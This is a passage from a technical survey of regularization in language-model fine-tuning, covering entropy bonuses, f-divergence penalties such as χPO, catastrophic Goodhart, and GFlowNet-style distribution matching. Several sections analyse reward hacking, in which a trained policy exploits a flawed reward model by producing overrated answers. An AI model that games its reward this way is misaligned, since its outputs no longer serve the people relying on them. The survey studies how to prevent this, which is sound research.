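Here H is the maximum length of an answer, |A| is the size of the vocabulary and |A*| is the number of optimal answers. The bias grows with length and vocabulary and shrinks when many answers are optimal. Shen's main experiment used α = 0.002 and answers of up to 3,072 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and few optimal answers, the formula gives a bias of about 71, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The bound is plainly too loose to predict results, but it is right about the effect of having more optimal answers. In a toy problem with 100,000 possible actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal and had no effect when 5 or fewer were.

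Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, describe the same conflict in control problems, where entropy aids exploration and robustness but can misdirect training when the task needs a precise, low-entropy policy.

Shen's remedy, AEnt, computes the entropy bonus over only the more probable tokens, leaving out the bottom quarter or third of the vocabulary at each position. It also adapts the bonus coefficient, α, to keep entropy within a target band. In one experiment the band was 0.15 to 0.24 nats per token, and α started at 0.002 and could move between 0.0006 and 0.009. For a second model the band was 0.35 to 0.62, and α started at 0.0003. The starting coefficients differed by a factor of almost seven, although both models had about 1.5 billion parameters.

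With a fixed coefficient, entropy stayed steady for the first 175 to 200 steps, then began to swing wildly, and accuracy stopped improving. The coefficient suited the early policy but became unsuitable as the policy changed. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the first model scored 45.0% with plain GRPO, 45.2% with a fixed bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. The second model scored 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4%, in the same order. Shen reported each method's best checkpoint, chosen by test score, which somewhat inflates every score.

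It is less clear why AEnt works. Dropping a third of a vocabulary of 100,000 reduces log|A| only from 11.5 to 11.1, so under the theory, the bias should barely change. With the reduced vocabulary, adaptive and constant coefficients gave similar test scores. The adaptive rule did, however, prevent a problem seen with the constant coefficient, where entropy and answer length rose sharply together and the model repeated its reasoning to no benefit.

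*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes other attempts to keep entropy from falling, during very long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on automatically checked tasks in mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. Sampling at a higher temperature only postponed the fall. Letting the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further in each update slowed it. A small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, was stronger and more stable, provided the team periodically reset the reference model so that the penalty did not stop progress. The KL penalty was therefore still worth keeping under a reward with few errors to exploit, at least for a model that could already reason well before this training.

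### Many correct answers or few

Some researchers report gains on reasoning tasks from raising entropy, while others report gains from lowering it. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the disagreement that fits Shen's formula. They took 200 problems from each of four tasks with verifiable rewards, counted the distinct correct solutions per problem, and measured how an entropy bonus changed pass@8.

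| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and many equations can be correct. Spreading probability across answers therefore often gives some to other correct ones, whereas in a logic puzzle with one solution it mostly goes to mistakes. The trend is regular, but four tasks are too few to locate the crossing point, and they differ in more than the number of solutions. Surprisingly, the bonus lowered pass@8 on two tasks, although allowing eight attempts should favour a varied policy.

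Gai and colleagues also explain why variety falls even though the KL-penalized optimum preserves the probability ratios between equally rewarded answers. Training can reward only the correct answers it samples, and it samples likely ones more often. An unusual correct answer that is never sampled gets no reward, so it becomes less likely relative to the correct answers that are sampled.

A uniform entropy bonus increases diversity by raising the probability of every unlikely answer, including wrong ones. Differential smoothing instead treats correct and wrong answers separately. If an answer is correct, it subtracts a multiple of the answer's log-probability from the training signal, which favours unusual correct answers. If the answer is wrong, it adds a multiple, which penalizes unusual mistakes more than common ones. On mathematics benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.9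 percentage points over plain GRPO, and pass@64 rose by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

The effect on variety appears at large numbers of attempts. Plain GRPO scored 9.5 points higher than the untrained base model with one attempt but 3.8 points lower with 8,192. GRPO with differential smoothing scored higher than the base model in both cases, by 12.7 and 1.6 points. However, plain GRPO scored slightly higher than the version with smoothing at 16, 64 and 128 attempts.

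Differential smoothing works because a checker can identify the correct answers. With a learned reward, the developer would have to substitute a high proxy score for correctness, and the method would then encourage variety among high-scoring answers, including overrated ones. An unusual answer that exploits the reward model would receive both an inflated score and the bonus for being unusual.

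## Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence

With β at 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies an answer's probability, relative to other answers, by about 22,000 for each extra point of proxy reward, even if the reward model awarded that point by mistake. A larger entropy weight slows this growth but leaves it exponential. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance changes the form of the growth.

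Some researchers replace the KL penalty to get more varied answers, and others do so to protect against the reward model's errors. Different penalties suit these two aims.

### The general penalty and its optimum

Let u stand for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. An f-divergence is the reference model's average of f(u), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, −log u gives the forward KL, and ½(u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The objective becomes

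average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers − β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref)

Moving a little probability onto an answer gains its reward, r, and costs β f′(u), where f′ is the slope of f. At the optimum, no transfer of probability between answers can help, so r − β f′(u) has the same value, λ, for every answer that the policy still uses. Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(x, y) − λ)/β )

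(f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative f′, and λ makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. For the reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, its inverse is an exponential, and the formula reduces to the usual optimum under a KL penalty.

The slope is the rate at which the penalty grows as an answer becomes more likely. The table below shows the slope for several penalties and its effect when one answer scores one point above all the others. It covers two cases, one where the reference model gives the top-scoring answer a probability of 10% and one where that probability is one in a million. The α-divergences form a family between the two KL directions. All penalties use β = 0.1 except Jensen-Shannon, which uses β = 0.2 because it is half as strong as the others for small changes.

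| Penalty | Price f′(u) | u at the optimum, with s = (r − λ)/β | Final probability, from 10% | Final probability, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1/u | −1/s | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√u) | 1/(1 − s/2)² | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | eˢ/(2 − eˢ) | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | eˢ⁻¹ | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| Chi-squared | u − 1 | 1 + s, or 0 if that is negative | 100% | 0.0011% |
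| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | u + log u | solution of u + log u = s | 71.8% | 0.0009% |

When the top answer starts at 10%, the forward KL leaves the other answers with about 9% of the probability, while the reverse KL leaves them with 0.04%. This is why people recommend the forward KL for variety. However, its marginal penalty, the added penalty per unit of probability given to an answer, never rises by more than β above its starting value. An answer with a large enough reward can therefore take most of the probability, no matter how rare it was. The marginal penalties of the Jensen-Shannon and α-divergences level off too.

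The marginal chi-squared penalty rises in proportion to u, so a one-in-a-million answer remains negligible. In the 10% case, however, the same penalty removes every other answer, because its marginal value is finite at u = 0 and the optimal policy can drop low-scoring answers. Adding the reverse KL prevents this, because the marginal KL penalty falls without limit as u approaches zero. With β halved to match the rest of the table, the combined penalty leaves the other answers 0.04%, the same as the reverse KL alone. It leaves them 28% at β = 0.1, but only because adding two penalties at that β doubles the strength for small changes.

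If the rare answer is an exploit, the forward KL gives almost no protection against it, although in the 10% case it preserves the ordinary answers better than the reverse KL does. A real training run might never sample an answer that rare, but then the protection comes from the limits of the search, not from the penalty.

### f-DPO and the price of variety

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to penalties of this kind, under the name f-DPO. At the optimum, the reward equals β f′(u) plus λ, and λ cancels between two answers to the same prompt, as the Z terms do in DPO. The loss is

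−log σ( β f′(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f′(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The derivation requires a slope function that has an inverse and is undefined at zero, which keeps every answer's probability above zero. Both KL directions, the α-divergences between them and the Jensen-Shannon divergence qualify, but chi-squared does not.

The choice of f also changes what the policy learns from each comparison. With the forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u, so starting from the reference policy, even an unlimited increase in the preferred answer's probability adds only β to the difference inside the loss. Cutting the rejected answer's probability to a tenth adds 9β. The loss therefore trains the policy mostly to make rejected answers unlikely, with little control over where the freed probability goes.

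In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence. The reverse KL produced the lowest entropy and the forward KL the highest, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence in between. PPO was trained on the same classifier that scored the results, so it had no flawed proxy to exploit. The paper does not examine whether f-DPO's reward falls at larger divergences.

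The second experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The researchers sampled 25 answers per prompt and measured their variety in several ways. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of the answers overlaps, so a lower score means more variety. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are not repeats, so a higher score means more variety.

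| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy here is presumably the share of human comparisons that the trained model ranks correctly, so guessing would score 50%. At 54.3%, the forward-KL model had learned little about which answers people prefer. A model that has learned little also stays close to its starting point, which already gave varied answers. The table has no row for the reference model and doesn't compare models at equal accuracy or equal distance from it, so some of the extra variety may reflect weaker training.

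The Jensen-Shannon penalty increases variety only slightly, but it looks like the best compromise because it lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points. At the two other sampling temperatures tested, however, its self-BLEU was slightly worse than ordinary DPO's.

The methods ranked differently when GPT-4 judged their answers to MT-Bench's open-ended questions. Jensen-Shannon beat the reverse KL, despite having lower accuracy, and also beat the α-divergence, which did slightly better than the forward KL. Moving a short way from the reverse KL may therefore improve quality, but the most varied model was not the best. The comparison covers only finished models, so it doesn't show how quality changed during training.

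In online training, PPO learns to predict the reward, and developers usually include the KL penalty in that reward. Wang and colleagues found that the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties fluctuated so much that PPO's predictions became unstable. Moving the penalty out of the reward and into a separate loss term worked better.

### f-PO keeps the target

Despite its similar name, f-PO changes a different part of the method. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, keep the ordinary KL-penalized optimum as the target distribution and change only the divergence that measures how far the policy still is from it. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, every version would reach the same policy, with the same variety. The choice of divergence matters only because real training falls short. (Whether the direction of the KL or the target itself determines variety is a question for methods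 that train towards a distribution.)

For a pair of answers, let Δ be the difference that appears inside the DPO loss, and let ε be a small smoothing constant. The loss is

(1 − ε) · f( σ(Δ)/(1 − ε) ) + ε · f( σ(−Δ)/ε )

This becomes the DPO loss when f(u) = −log u and ε approaches zero. When f(u) = u log u, it becomes the loss of EXO, an earlier method. Han and colleagues call the first case reverse KL and the second forward KL, the opposite of the usage here. The α-divergences again interpolate between the two.

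f-PO did much better than DPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 chose f-PO's summaries over the ones marked as preferred in the dataset 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for EXO and 30.5% for DPO. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so f-PO's lead over EXO is uncertain, but its lead over DPO is too large to be noise.

In a sweep on the dialogue data, the best α was 0.1, close to EXO. For the benchmark tests on larger models, the researchers used SimPO's reference-free scores and set α to 0.99 in three of the four configurations and 0.925 in the other. These values are close to the DPO end of the family, where the loss is almost the same as SimPO's. The gains over SimPO were correspondingly small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The researchers reported the best result over a range of α.

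Han and colleagues did not measure variety, and neither f-PO nor f-DPO comes with a test of overoptimization.

### Chi-squared and the spread of reward errors

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use a chi-squared penalty to protect against relying too heavily on the reward model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, they argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of how far a reward model can be trusted, and that chi-squared is a better one.

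The core of the argument is short. Developers fit the reward model to answers from the reference model, so they can hope that its error e is small on average over those answers. Let ε now be the root-mean-square error there. The policy's average error is the reference model's average of u · e, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

average error under π ≤ ε · √C, where C is the average of u over the policy's answers

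C equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. If the policy is identical to the reference model, C = 1 and the error is unchanged. The possible error grows with the square root of C.

The reward model from the earlier example, which overrates one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers by 2 points, has a root-mean-square error of 0.02. A policy that puts 10% of its probability on the overrated answers has a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats from the reference model, but C is about 101, so the chi-squared bound on the average error is 0.201. The actual average error is 0.2, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

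The inequality also explains how a penalty helps. For any β above zero, ε√C is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), so

gold reward ≥ proxy reward − β · D_χ² − β/2 − ε²/(2β)

where D_χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The last two terms do not depend on the policy. Maximizing the penalized proxy therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the gold reward. The KL penalty's guarantee can break down when rare errors are very large. The chi-squared version needs only a small mean squared error, and that is roughly what fitting a reward model to data provides.

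The guarantee weakens quickly as the KL divergence grows. C is at least the exponential of the KL divergence, so at 7.4 nats it is at least 1,600, and the bound on the average error is at least 40 times the original error. Long answers make this worse because C multiplies over tokens, while KL only adds up. If each of 100 tokens independently contributed a factor of 1.1, C would be almost 14,000, even if all the changes were harmless and stylistic.

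### χPO and its guarantee

The DPO derivation does not work for chi-squared alone, because the penalty lets probabilities fall to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add the reverse KL, which makes the slope u + log u. Their method, χPO, is DPO with log u replaced by

φ(u) = u + log u

The loss also clips the difference to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. The theory works equally well with any smaller positive weight on the KL term.

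The extra u has little effect on answers that become less likely, but it makes the probability of answers that become more likely grow roughly linearly with reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty raises an answer's probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β, while the KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. At β = 0.005 they are 201 and about e²⁰⁰, and the second is too large to matter in practice.

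The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π* one might have hoped to find. With a suitable β and probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's gold reward falls short of π*'s by at most a constant multiple of

V · e²ᴿ · √( C* · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, V is a limit on the reward differences those policies imply, and C* is the value of C for π*. The guarantee depends on C only for the comparison policy π*. The corresponding results for methods like DPO depend on the worst C of any policy in the family, so one badly covered policy can make the guarantee useless. χPO should do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, and never much worse than the reference model, for which C is 1.

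The theorem assumes that both answers in each pair come from the reference model and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some true reward between 0 and R. It also assumes that the model can represent the optimum of the mixed penalty. Choosing the best β requires knowing C*, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to select β from data. A β chosen without that knowledge still gives a guarantee, but with C* in place of its square root.

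The Bradley-Terry assumption matters most. People's preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and then no single reward describes them. The paper proves that for general preferences, which allow such cycles, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. Even under Bradley-Terry, the factor e²ᴿ is about 400 for R = 3, and |Π| is enormous for a language model. The theorem shows how the shortfall scales with data and coverage, but the bound is too large to be of practical use.

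### The four-answer example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers to one prompt. With their parameter n set to 10, the reference model gives a probability of 50% to a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5, 5% to a good answer with a reward of 1, 5% to a bad answer with a reward of 0, and 40% to a filler answer, also with a reward of 0. The developer has ten comparisons and is choosing between the true reward function and a wrong one that swaps the rewards of the good and bad answers.

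If none of the twenty sampled answers is the good or the bad one, which happens about 12% of the time, the data cannot distinguish the two functions. Suppose the developer ends up with the wrong one. The optimal policies can then be computed exactly:

| Policy | Safe answer | Bad answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0% | 5.0% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.01 |
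| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 6.3% | 93.7% | 0.968 | 0.032 | 0.24 |
| Mixed chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 72.3% | 25.9% | 0.620 | 0.364 | 0.66 |
| KL penalty, best β (0.56) | 62.0% | 15.2% | 0.462 | 0.335 | 1.00 |
| Mixed chi-squared, best β (0.14) | 73.2% | 20.4% | 0.570 | 0.373 | 0.75 |

At β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy almost always gives the bad answer and earns about a tenth of the reference model's reward. The mixed penalty limits the bad answer to about five times its original probability, and the policy improves on the reference model even though the proxy is wrong.

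Most of that difference comes from using the same β for both penalties. With the best β for each, the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.04. The mixed penalty still reaches a higher maximum, so in this example it does more than delay the damage. A KL penalty strong enough to suppress the bad answer also leaves 20% of the probability on the worthless filler, so the tuned KL policy is more varied than the mixed-penalty policy but scores lower.

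With n = 1,000, the good and bad answers start at 0.05% each and the filler at 49.9%. The best KL-penalized policy gets a reward of 0.470 and the best mixed-penalty policy gets 0.497, compared with 0.5 for always giving the safe answer. Though the mixed penalty does better here, a tuned KL penalty also gets close to the safe answer's reward as n grows. Huang and colleagues show that DPO fails in this example when β is at or below 1/(2 log n), but they need a more elaborate example to show that it fails for every β.

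### The summarization test

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the final checkpoint of each run against a baseline. The win rates are averages over three random seeds, with standard errors:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
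| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO and DPO are statistically indistinguishable at DPO's standard setting of one pass with β = 0.05. χPO does much better when training is too long or the penalty too weak for DPO. Its best result in the table, 56.5%, is within the error of DPO's best, 55.8%.

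Even that comparison may make χPO look better than it is. In runs measured every 250 steps, DPO peaked after about half a pass through the data and then declined, so its best checkpoint probably beat the final one in the table. Stopping DPO at its peak might have matched or exceeded χPO's performance. However, the early peak was noisy across seeds.

Using the same β for both methods also makes the test uneven. χPO's penalty is the KL penalty plus a chi-squared term, so at equal β it is always stronger than DPO's, and the χPO policies did stay much closer to the reference model. A fair test would include larger β for DPO and compare the methods at matched KL. It would also measure variety, which this experiment did not.

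So the evidence supports greater tolerance of bad settings, but not better peak performance. That tolerance is useful because developers rarely have a gold standard for tuning β. It is limited, though, since χPO's win rate at β = 0.05 fell by about 8 points between two and four passes. The paper describes χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in its table differ by a factor of ten.

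### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The KL penalty has a more extreme weakness when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while earning no more gold reward than the reference model does. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

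The policy achieves it by occasionally producing an answer that the proxy reward vastly overrates. Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the total probability of such answers to 1/t gains at least one point of average proxy reward. The table compares the approximate penalty for gaining that point with the penalty when large errors are exponentially rare.

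| Error threshold t | KL cost, tail 1/t³ | KL cost, tail e⁻ᵗ | Chi-squared cost, tail 1/t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 1 nat | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 1 nat | 500,000 |

Under the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain an extra point of reward shrinks towards zero as the policy moves towards larger and rarer errors. The chi-squared divergence needed rises instead, as the bound ε√C implies when the mean squared error is finite. With a tail heavier than 1/t², the mean squared error is infinite and the chi-squared penalty fails too.

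Kwa and colleagues point out that such a policy is only one way to score highly, and that training might well find another. Capping the reward also removes the problem. The weakness extends beyond KL. If errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, discarding every answer below a proxy threshold and raising that threshold returns the average gold reward to its starting value.

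They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, so their tails were light. Random strings of tokens gave one ambiguous result but no clear sign of a heavy tail. A search for high-scoring token sequences raised the larger model's score only from 0.33 to 2.24. The sequence it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

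Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues and others have measured. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the gold reward at the KL-penalized optimum rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Real policies get worse instead, most likely because the errors are not independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be the case in practice. For example, errors that favour long or flattering answers can be modest in size and still train a policy to give worse answers.

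### When the proxy is only correlated with quality

Laidlaw and colleagues' correlated-proxies argument for chi-squared avoids the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues cite 2024 work by Laidlaw and colleagues for showing that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed instead penalizing changes in how often a policy reaches each state. When a language model writes one answer to each prompt, the final state is the whole answer, so the two kinds of penalty are largely equivalent, which leaves the choice of divergence.

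Suppose that across the reference model's answers, the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages under the reference model. The gold reward then equals ρ times the proxy reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a policy raises the proxy by G standard deviations, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how far the remainder can fall, and

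gold gain ≥ ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(2D_χ² − G²)

The correlation alone cannot give a stronger guarantee, because for every policy, some gold reward with that correlation makes the two sides equal. Maximizing the right-hand side is therefore a form of robust optimization against the worst gold reward consistent with that correlation.

If proxy and gold reward have a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward with the smallest possible χ² divergence has 2D_χ² = 1 and a guaranteed gold gain of 0.8. If the policy makes the same proxy gain but 2D_χ² reaches 2.8, the guaranteed gold gain falls to zero. That divergence corresponds to at most 1.3 nats of KL. At 7.4 nats, the proxy gain would have to exceed 24 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any improvement in gold reward.

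Policies trained with human feedback often move further than 1.3 nats and still improve, so the worst case is evidently too pessimistic for ordinary reward models. The worst-case gold reward penalizes exactly the changes the policy made, except those the proxy justifies. A real reward model's errors have their own pattern, and a less cautious penalty would need information about that pattern, which a single correlation does not contain.

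## Matching a reward-weighted distribution, including GFlowNet training

A developer who chooses a penalty also chooses a target distribution, usually without writing it down. In distribution matching, the developer first specifies how probable each answer should be, normally as an increasing function of its reward, and then trains the policy to sample answers with those probabilities. If the policy matches the target, a good answer that scores slightly below the best one is still sampled with the probability the developer gave it.

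Many papers present matching a reward-weighted distribution as a cure for diversity collapse, but most of them train towards the same target distribution, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. It is therefore unclear why the policy should end up more varied, or why a flawed proxy reward should do less damage.

### Distributional policy gradients

An early motive was to control properties of a model's output as a whole. For example, a developer may want half of all generated texts to mention women, which no score for a single text can express. In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues defined target distributions that meet such conditions while staying as close as possible to the original model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, explain how this kind of training relates to ordinary reinforcement learning.

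The method, called distributional policy gradients, minimizes the forward KL between the target p and the policy π, which is the average of log p − log π over answers drawn from p. Developers can't sample from p to get training data, so the method samples from the policy and weights each answer by p(y|x)/π(y|x). An answer that is ten times as likely under p as under π gets a weight of 10.

The policy cannot maximize this weight as it would a reward, because the weight's average over the policy's answers is 1 for every policy that gives each answer some probability. Korbak and colleagues subtract that average from each weight, which makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. The update then multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by p/π − 1, whereas minimizing the reverse KL to the same target multiplies it by log(p/π).

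| Target probability divided by policy probability | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 4,999 | 8.5 |

Both pushes vanish when the policy matches the target. Until then, the forward KL pushes much harder on answers the policy neglects, which is why people call it "mode covering" (a mode is a peak in the distribution). The reverse KL pushes harder against answers the policy overuses. If the reward model is flawed, the neglected answers include any exploit the policy has rarely produced, so the forward KL also raises an exploit's probability faster than the reverse KL does once the exploit is sampled.

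In experiments on controlling the topic, sentiment and gender balance of generated text, subtracting the average made training more stable and let the model meet the conditions with fewer samples. The researchers specified these conditions themselves, so there was no learned reward for the model to exploit.

In 2023, Go and colleagues extended the approach to other f-divergences under the name f-DPG. As in f-PO, the divergence measures the distance to a target the developer has already chosen. *MaD-RL* (2026) covers the simpler case where the developer knows what share of answers should fall into each category. It estimates the policy's current shares by counting sampled answers and can compute a reward from the KL divergence in either direction.

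### Trajectory balance

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build an object one piece at a time and are trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a positive number assigned to it. Probability flows like water that enters at the starting point and divides at every choice. If the flows balance everywhere, the amount reaching each finished object equals its number. The total flow is Z, the sum of all the numbers.

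For a whole path, the trajectory-balance condition requires Z times the product of the forward step probabilities to equal the number attached to the object times the product of the backward step probabilities. For text, each backward step has probability 1, because removing the last token is the only way to undo a step. The condition therefore reduces to Z(x) · π(y|x) = the number attached to y.

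GFlowNet papers call that number the reward, which invites confusion, because a reward model's score can be negative. For language models, the usual choice is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Taking logarithms, define the gap for an answer as

δ(y) = log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β

The trajectory-balance loss is δ². It is zero for every answer only if π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

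As an example of one update, suppose that β = 0.25 and that a quarter of the reference model's answers to a prompt have a reward of 1, while the rest have a reward of 0. The policy is still a copy of the reference model, and the initial guess for log Z is 1. Training samples four answers, one of which has a reward of 1. That answer's gap is 1 + 0 − 4 = −3, and each of the others has a gap of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.

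Gradient descent on δ² changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to −2δ, so it raises the good answer's with a weight of 6 and lowers each of the others' with a weight of 2. It also adjusts the guess for log Z in proportion to the sum of the gaps, which is zero here. Training then samples new answers and repeats the calculation.

The true log Z in this example is about 2.67. When training reaches this value and all the gaps are zero, good answers are 3.8 times as probable as they were under the reference model, and bad answers are 0.07 times as probable. Good answers then have about 95% of the probability. If the policy overshoots, the gap for good answers becomes positive and the next update lowers their probability.

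### The same optimum as the KL penalty

When all the trajectory balance gaps are zero, the policy is exactly the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. If the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point and β is 0.25, both methods multiply its odds against a correctly scored answer by e⁴, or about 55. At the optimum, trajectory balance therefore gives no more protection against such errors than the KL penalty does, and the policy is equally varied under both.

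The connection also holds during training. If the answers come from the current policy, the average gradient of δ² is the average of 2δ · ∇log π. Any term that is the same for every answer to a prompt drops out of that average, because the probabilities sum to one. So log Z drops out, whatever its value, leaving twice the gradient of the reverse KL to the target, which is the usual KL-penalized policy gradient multiplied by a constant. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove in *FlowRL* that the expected gradients are equivalent, even though they present their method as an alternative to reward maximization.

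Any gain in gold reward must therefore have another source. Noise, step size and clipping differ between the two losses, so training may follow a different path, and the experiments with reference resets showed that methods with the same optimum can end at different gold rewards. The gain could also come from off-policy data. The gap should be zero for every answer, so training can use old samples or answers from another model, whereas an ordinary policy gradient needs fresh samples or a correction. Two other possible sources are a rescaled reward, which changes the effective β, and a target that differs in practice from the one in the method's derivation.

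Without the reference model, the target is proportional to exp(r/β), as with a pure entropy bonus, and has the same weakness. In *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) train an image generator on learned scores of human preference. They warn that if the target omits the pretrained model, training may over-optimize the reward and lose what the generator had learned about natural images, so they multiply the reward term by the pretrained model's probability.

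### Whether the target itself has collapsed

If the KL-penalized target is already narrow, a better way of matching it can't restore variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this is the normal case. For two answers to the same prompt, the log of their probability ratio at the optimum is

log[π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β

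If two answers have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer is about 10⁴³ times as probable at the optimum with a β of 0.001, a reportedly common value. If their rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference ratio, so a correct but unusual solution remains unusual.

When the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, β determines which answer is more probable. In one of their examples, the two best answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. They are equally probable at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The answer with the higher reward is more probable below that value and less probable above it.

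GX-Chen and colleagues distinguish two uses of the KL divergence that people often conflate. As a penalty against the reference model, the forward KL gives a different target distribution from the reverse KL, as shown earlier, but that target can be just as narrow. If the KL instead measures the policy's distance to the target, minimizing it in either direction leads to the same distribution, provided the policy is flexible enough. They also prove that training with a forward-KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the forward KL's reputation for "mode covering" does not automatically apply to the penalty.

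The introduction to the original paper described the optimum as "often by construction unimodal", meaning that it has a single peak. The revised conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes targets whose mass "concentrates on a single high-reward region". This wording better fits the case where rewards are equal, because the target then keeps all of the reference model's peaks at their old relative heights.

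Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation or MARA, changes the rewards of good answers. The developer sets a threshold for "good". Among the sampled answers above it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every answer above the threshold then receives the reward

r(x, z) + β(log π_ref(y|x) for the anchor − log π_ref(y|x) for the answer itself)

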